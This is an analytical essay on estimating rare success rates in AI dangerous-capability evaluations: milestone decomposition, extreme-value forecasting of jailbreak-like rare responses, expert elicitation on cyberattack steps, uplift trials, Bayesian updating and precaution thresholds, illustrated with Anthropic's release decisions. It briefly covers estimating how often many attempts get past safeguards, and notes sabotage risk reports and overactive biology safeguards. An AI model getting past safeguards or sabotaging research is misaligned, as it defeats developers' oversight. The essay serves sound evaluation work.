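Evaluators can estimate the chance of success on a critical step without inferring it from ordinary test items. They can break the step into milestones, repeat it many times, extrapolate from the attempts that came closest, ask experts or run a trial with people. These methods have their own assumptions, and when success is rare they usually leave a wide range of possible success rates. A developer then has to decide what to do despite that uncertainty.

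### Milestones within a hard task

If a system completes a task 0.02% of the time, evaluators need 5,000 attempts on average to see one success. They can learn more from fewer attempts by dividing the task into milestones and starting the system from each one in turn. The chance of completing the task is then the product of the chances of getting from one milestone to the next.

Suppose the task has four equally hard milestones. The system passes each about 12% of the time, since 0.12⁴ is about 0.02%, the success rate for the whole task. With 50 attempts at each milestone, 200 in all, multiplying the four measured pass rates gives an estimate whose standard error is about 77% of its value. Evaluators who counted only completed tasks would need about 8,400 attempts to get the same precision. The advantage is much smaller when success is less rare. For a task with a 2% success rate, 200 attempts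 give a relative standard error of 36% with milestones and 49% without them.

Milestones also help when the system never completes the task. If it passes each of the first three milestones half the time but fails all 50 attempts at the last one, its success rate on the last is at most about 6% (with 95% confidence), so its success rate on the whole task is at most about 0.7%. Fifty failures at the whole task would show only that this rate is at most about 6%.

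These calculations assume that every successful route passes through the milestones and that someone knows the route well enough to set up the intermediate stages. If nobody has completed a step, its last stages may be unknown. A system may also do better from a clean starting point that evaluators have prepared than from its own flawed intermediate work.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) say in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that the gradual assessment in BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, helps evaluators tell different kinds of failure apart. Averaging the milestone scores into a single number would lose this benefit. A system that always passes four of five milestones and never passes the fifth scores 80%, even though it cannot do the task.

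### Forecasting from the most extreme results

Repeating the whole step requires fewer assumptions, but the result applies only to the instructions and tools that the evaluators used. Another way of asking might succeed far more often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand requests, while users send billions, so the researchers wanted to predict how dangerous the worst request would be among far more requests than they had tested.

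They first measure each test request's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They can sample many answers and count. If they are looking for one particular sentence, they can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words, which works even when p is far too small for sampling to reveal. They then convert p into a score:

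ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory implies that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of the scores takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the tail is approximately a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. Among n requests, the worst should have a score that about one request in n exceeds, so they set S equal to 1/n and solve for the score:

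ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the top 1% begins at a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 2,400.

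Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

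The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. A curve that fits typical requests well can therefore predict the worst ones poorly. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The extreme-value method's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, and in 75% of cases it correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

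The method is much less suitable for a critical step that no system has completed. If every attempt fails, every measured probability is zero, the scores are infinitely low and there is no line to fit. Calculating a tiny probability directly doesn't help either, because the evaluator has to know the answer in advance, and a complex task may have countless correct answers. In the test with whole answers, success was rare because developers had trained the model to refuse, whereas success on a critical step may be rare because the system lacks the skill. The method also treats the tested and future requests as random draws from the same population, but a critical step is one particular task that may differ from everything in the sample.

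Extreme-value forecasting could still help estimate the chance that at least one of many attempts gets past a model's safeguards, which is a different part of a misuse pathway. But Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, and they forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets.

### Asking experts

Experts can combine test results with knowledge of the real task, but they may disagree about what the results mean. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour workshop on one step of a cyberattack, creating and deploying malware. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI would succeed 25% of the time. The experts then considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty and estimated, for each one, the group's chance of success if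 that was the hardest task its AI could solve.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached very different conclusions from the same information. The fourth task had taken the fastest human team about four hours. For a system that could solve it, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while two in the other each gave 33%. The first group thought such a system would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills. The second thought isolated puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of a real attack. Discussion may have widened the gap, since one expert in the first group moved from 40% to 55% after hearing the others.

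Murray works at SaferAI, and the organization's later and larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine attack scenarios. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the researchers estimate the expected damage per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

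The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack. The researchers first estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI, mainly from records of past attacks. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench.

Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. For each combination of factor and benchmark task, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. The full scenario required 50 of these sets. To save time, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded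 at least 85% of the time without AI, which loses little because steps that easy are not critical.

The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer and combined the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Over many runs, the spread of the results includes both the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreements.

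As the benchmark task became harder, experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, but their disagreement about the chance of success stayed about the same. This could be because a probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far experts can disagree. In the earlier workshop, which had only a few participants, the range of estimates for a chance of success did widen at harder tasks. Some experts were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and how far their best guess was from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts far from the consensus still gave narrow ranges.

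For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from a language model playing five kinds of cybersecurity expert, which a human expert checked. In the ransomware scenario, the model's estimates of success were close to the human ones, but its estimates of the increase in total risk were much lower, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

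Expert elicitation can produce estimates for steps that are too dangerous or expensive to test, and it shows where people disagree. But when experts reason from benchmark scores, they make the same inference as a psychometric model, using judgment instead of a fitted curve. Murray and colleagues call the distance between test results and their real-world meaning the "inference gap", and recommend uplift studies to narrow it.

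### Trials with people

A human uplift trial directly measures the increase in success if its participants, tasks and time limits resemble those of a real attempt. When success is rare, the trial needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 2% to 4%, it would need about 1,140 people in each group, whereas the Active Site trial had 153 in total.

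SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a well-powered trial costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. It suggests using trials to learn which benchmark results predict success in the laboratory. If participants failed because one model gave bad advice at a particular stage, evaluators could write test items about that stage and give them to every later model. These items would be a cheap substitute for repeating the trial, but a few trials would give only a few chances to check whether scores on them correlate with uplift.

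### Updating a psychometric forecast with direct results

An analyst who has both an ability scale and some attempts at the critical step can combine them. The scale can supply a prior for the success rate on the step. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the success rates that make the observed results more likely.

The earlier forecast for a hard step had a best guess of a 2% chance of success, with a standard error of 1.5 logits in difficulty. Averaged over that uncertainty, the chance is about 5%. If the system then fails 20 independent attempts, the average falls to 1.7%. One success in 20 would instead put it at about 4%, and two would raise it to 7.5%.

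A beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion, shows how much the prior counts. If the prior has mean m and carries as much weight as ν attempts, and the system succeeds in s of n real attempts, the updated mean is

(νm + s)/(ν + n)

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also uses beta distributions for its estimates, partly because they are easy to update with observed successes and failures. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the 5% forecast has ν of about 6.5. A forecast based on thousands of ordinary items can therefore have only as much weight as six or seven attempts at the step itself.

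An analyst who is overconfident in the scale will give direct evidence too little weight. Suppose the analyst gives a forecast success rate of 0.02% as much weight as 1,000 real attempts, and the system then succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts. The updated estimate is only about 0.2%, far below the observed 10%. If the forecast were right, two or more successes would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 20 attempts. The analyst should discard the forecast and conclude that the step does not fit the scale or that its assumed difficulty was badly wrong.

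The scale is more useful when a new system arrives, because the analyst can combine evidence about the step's difficulty from an older system's failures with the new system's higher ability. If the older system's estimated success rate is 1.7% and the new system is one logit more able, a rough forecast for its success rate is 4.5%. This forecast is a better starting point than one that ignores the old results, as long as the new system has not gained a narrow skill that the scale does not measure.

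### When a precaution is worth its cost

A developer has to turn the estimate into a decision. Let q be the chance that a system has crossed a capability threshold, C the cost of a needless precaution and L the loss from missing a real danger. Taking the precaution has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, because it is wasted only if the system is safe. Doing nothing has an expected cost of qL. The precaution is worthwhile when qL is greater than (1 − q)C, which means

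q > C/(C + L)

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a needless precaution, the developer should act when q exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold is 9% at a ratio of 10 and 0.1% at a ratio of 1,000.

The loss L should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent, less the cost of taking it. If safeguards would stop half the harm, L is about half as large, and the 2% threshold rises to about 4%. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological danger is far worse than a false alarm, but gives no ratio. The ratio of 50 is only an illustration. People who agree on the evidence can decide differently because they disagree about C and L.

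The chance of having crossed the threshold also differs from the chance of success on a step. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a 10% success rate on the critical step. In the running example, the average forecast is 5%, but there is a 13% chance that the true rate is above 10%. With L at 50 times C, the developer should take the precaution. After 20 failures, the chance of having crossed the threshold falls to 0.9%, and the precaution is no longer justified. If one of the 20 attempts had succeeded, the chance would be about 7%, and the precaution would still be justified.

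### The precision that different decisions need

Ranking systems is the least demanding use of an ability scale. If two systems differ by half a logit and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the analyst will rank them correctly about 96% of the time. An error in the critical step's difficulty shifts the forecasts for both systems in the same direction and does not change their order. The ranking can still be wrong for that step if one system has an unusual narrow skill.

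A rough probability is often enough to decide whether to run further tests, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. In the example with a 13% chance of danger, taking the precaution at once has an expected cost of 0.87C. If the developer first makes 20 attempts at the step and takes the precaution only if at least one succeeds, the expected cost falls to 0.54C, including the risk of missing a real danger. The developer should therefore be willing to spend up to a third of the cost of the precaution on those attempts, provided it doesn't release the system in the meantime.

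Ruling out danger takes much more precision, because the developer needs good evidence that q is below 2%, and an error of only about 0.7 logits is enough to double a small probability. Without a prior, the developer would need 38 consecutive failures to be 98% confident that the success rate is below 10%, compared with 14 using the prior from the ability scale. Saving 24 attempts could matter a great deal if each one took weeks, but the saving is only as reliable as the assumed error in difficulty.

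### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, without having determined that the model needed them. The threshold for these safeguards covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it.

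According to Anthropic's report on the safeguards, the new model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons. Anthropic concluded it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. It called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. It did rule out a need for the next, stricter level.

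This policy requires evidence that the model is safe, as the decision rule does when L is much larger than C. Anthropic did not publish a probability that the model had crossed the threshold, or say what probability would have been low enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was acting on a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evidence behind the decision and the biological tests of seven other developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Benchmarks with fixed questions and automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached the top scores on most of the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out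 so much of the real work.

They also found that developers often published too little for outsiders to interpret the other tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a weapon, with or without the model. Those who had only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. No model could have reached the threshold if scores were capped at 100%, and Anthropic had not said whether they were.

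Even so, Ho and Berg considered the decision largely justified. The evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they made the danger plausible enough that nobody could rule it out. This fits the decision rule, under which weak evidence of danger can justify a precaution if the possible loss is large enough. The decision is therefore only weak evidence that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous.

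### How Anthropic justifies its decisions now

By 2026 Anthropic was assessing whether models had reached a harder biology threshold, the ability to substitute for the scarce experts needed to create novel weapons. In June Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below this threshold, but with much less clarity than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

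The November evidence on Mythos 5.2 came partly from expert teams who used the model on demanding research problems and had their reports graded. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's account. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants believed that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered.

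These exercises come much closer to the hard steps than multiple-choice questions, and the low feasibility scores are a good reason to think that something important is still missing. The scores also depend on the judgment of a few people. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but asks what result would have shown that it had, and doubts that the method will detect the first dangerous model in advance. If a developer does not fix a trigger beforehand, it can interpret each modest improvement as still not enough to cross the threshold.

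Anthropic has had a similar difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed to publishing written reports on the risk of sabotage for all later models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Its broader risk reports now cover several dangers, and its February report includes an overall "risk-benefit determination". A written argument can combine evidence that no single score captures, but readers can check it only if the developer states what would change the conclusion.

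A developer can also justify a release partly by its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The company offers Fable to everyone because Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted organizations access to Mythos. A developer that takes this approach has to show that the safeguards work, rather than that the model lacks a dangerous skill.

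### Proportionate testing and the cost of acting too often

Testing every model as thoroughly as possible would be slow and expensive, and it would add little for models that clearly lack the relevant skills. Mougan and colleagues, who include staff of the European Commission's AI Office, apply the EU's legal principle of proportionality to this problem. Under this principle, an evaluation should be suitable (it provides enough information about the risk) and necessary (no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as informative), and its burden should not clearly outweigh its benefit.

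They recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. In their example, a developer first gives a model simplified cybersecurity tasks with strong hints about where the weakness is. If the model clearly fails even then, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so the developer moves on to more realistic tasks with fewer hints.

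A system that fails the cheap test is less likely to be dangerous, but how much less depends on how often dangerous systems pass it. Suppose there is a 13% chance that a system is dangerous, and 80% of safe systems fail the test. If 90% of dangerous systems pass, a failure lowers the chance of danger to 1.8%, just below the 2% limit. If only 80% of them pass, a failure lowers it to 3.6%, and the developer should keep testing. A dangerous system could fail because evaluators gave it poor tools or because its narrow skill helps only with the real step. Cheap tests also rule out few leading models, because these models already pass most of them.

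The main objection to taking precautions against any danger that nobody can rule out is that developers would take them too often. When the chance of danger is exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 precautions are needless. If one missed danger is as bad as 50 needless precautions, acting is still slightly better than not acting. But if it is only as bad as five, the developer should wait until the chance reaches 17%, and acting at 2% would be very wasteful.

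Uncertainty alone can also trigger the rule. With a threshold at a 10% success rate and an error of 1.5 logits, the developer can rule out danger only if its best estimate of the success rate is below about 0.5%. With an error of 2.5 logits, the estimate has to be below 0.07%. A developer following the rule with errors this large might treat every new model as dangerous, and the rule would then no longer help it distinguish between models.

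This objection is strong against a precaution with a high C, such as withholding a model, but much weaker against an extra test or a safeguard the developer can later remove. C can also fall with experience. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that reduced by about 85% how often biology questions sent users to a less capable model. Safeguards that interfere less with legitimate work have a lower C, so a developer can justify using them at a smaller chance of danger.

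Mougan and colleagues try to reconcile proportionality with precaution by giving considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for measuring how much information an evaluation provides or weighing it against the burden of running it. For a critical step, evaluators may never become confident enough by running more of the same cheap tests, because these don't measure the step's difficulty. A proportionate policy would then move sooner to a few direct attempts at the step or a safe substitute, even though each attempt costs far more.
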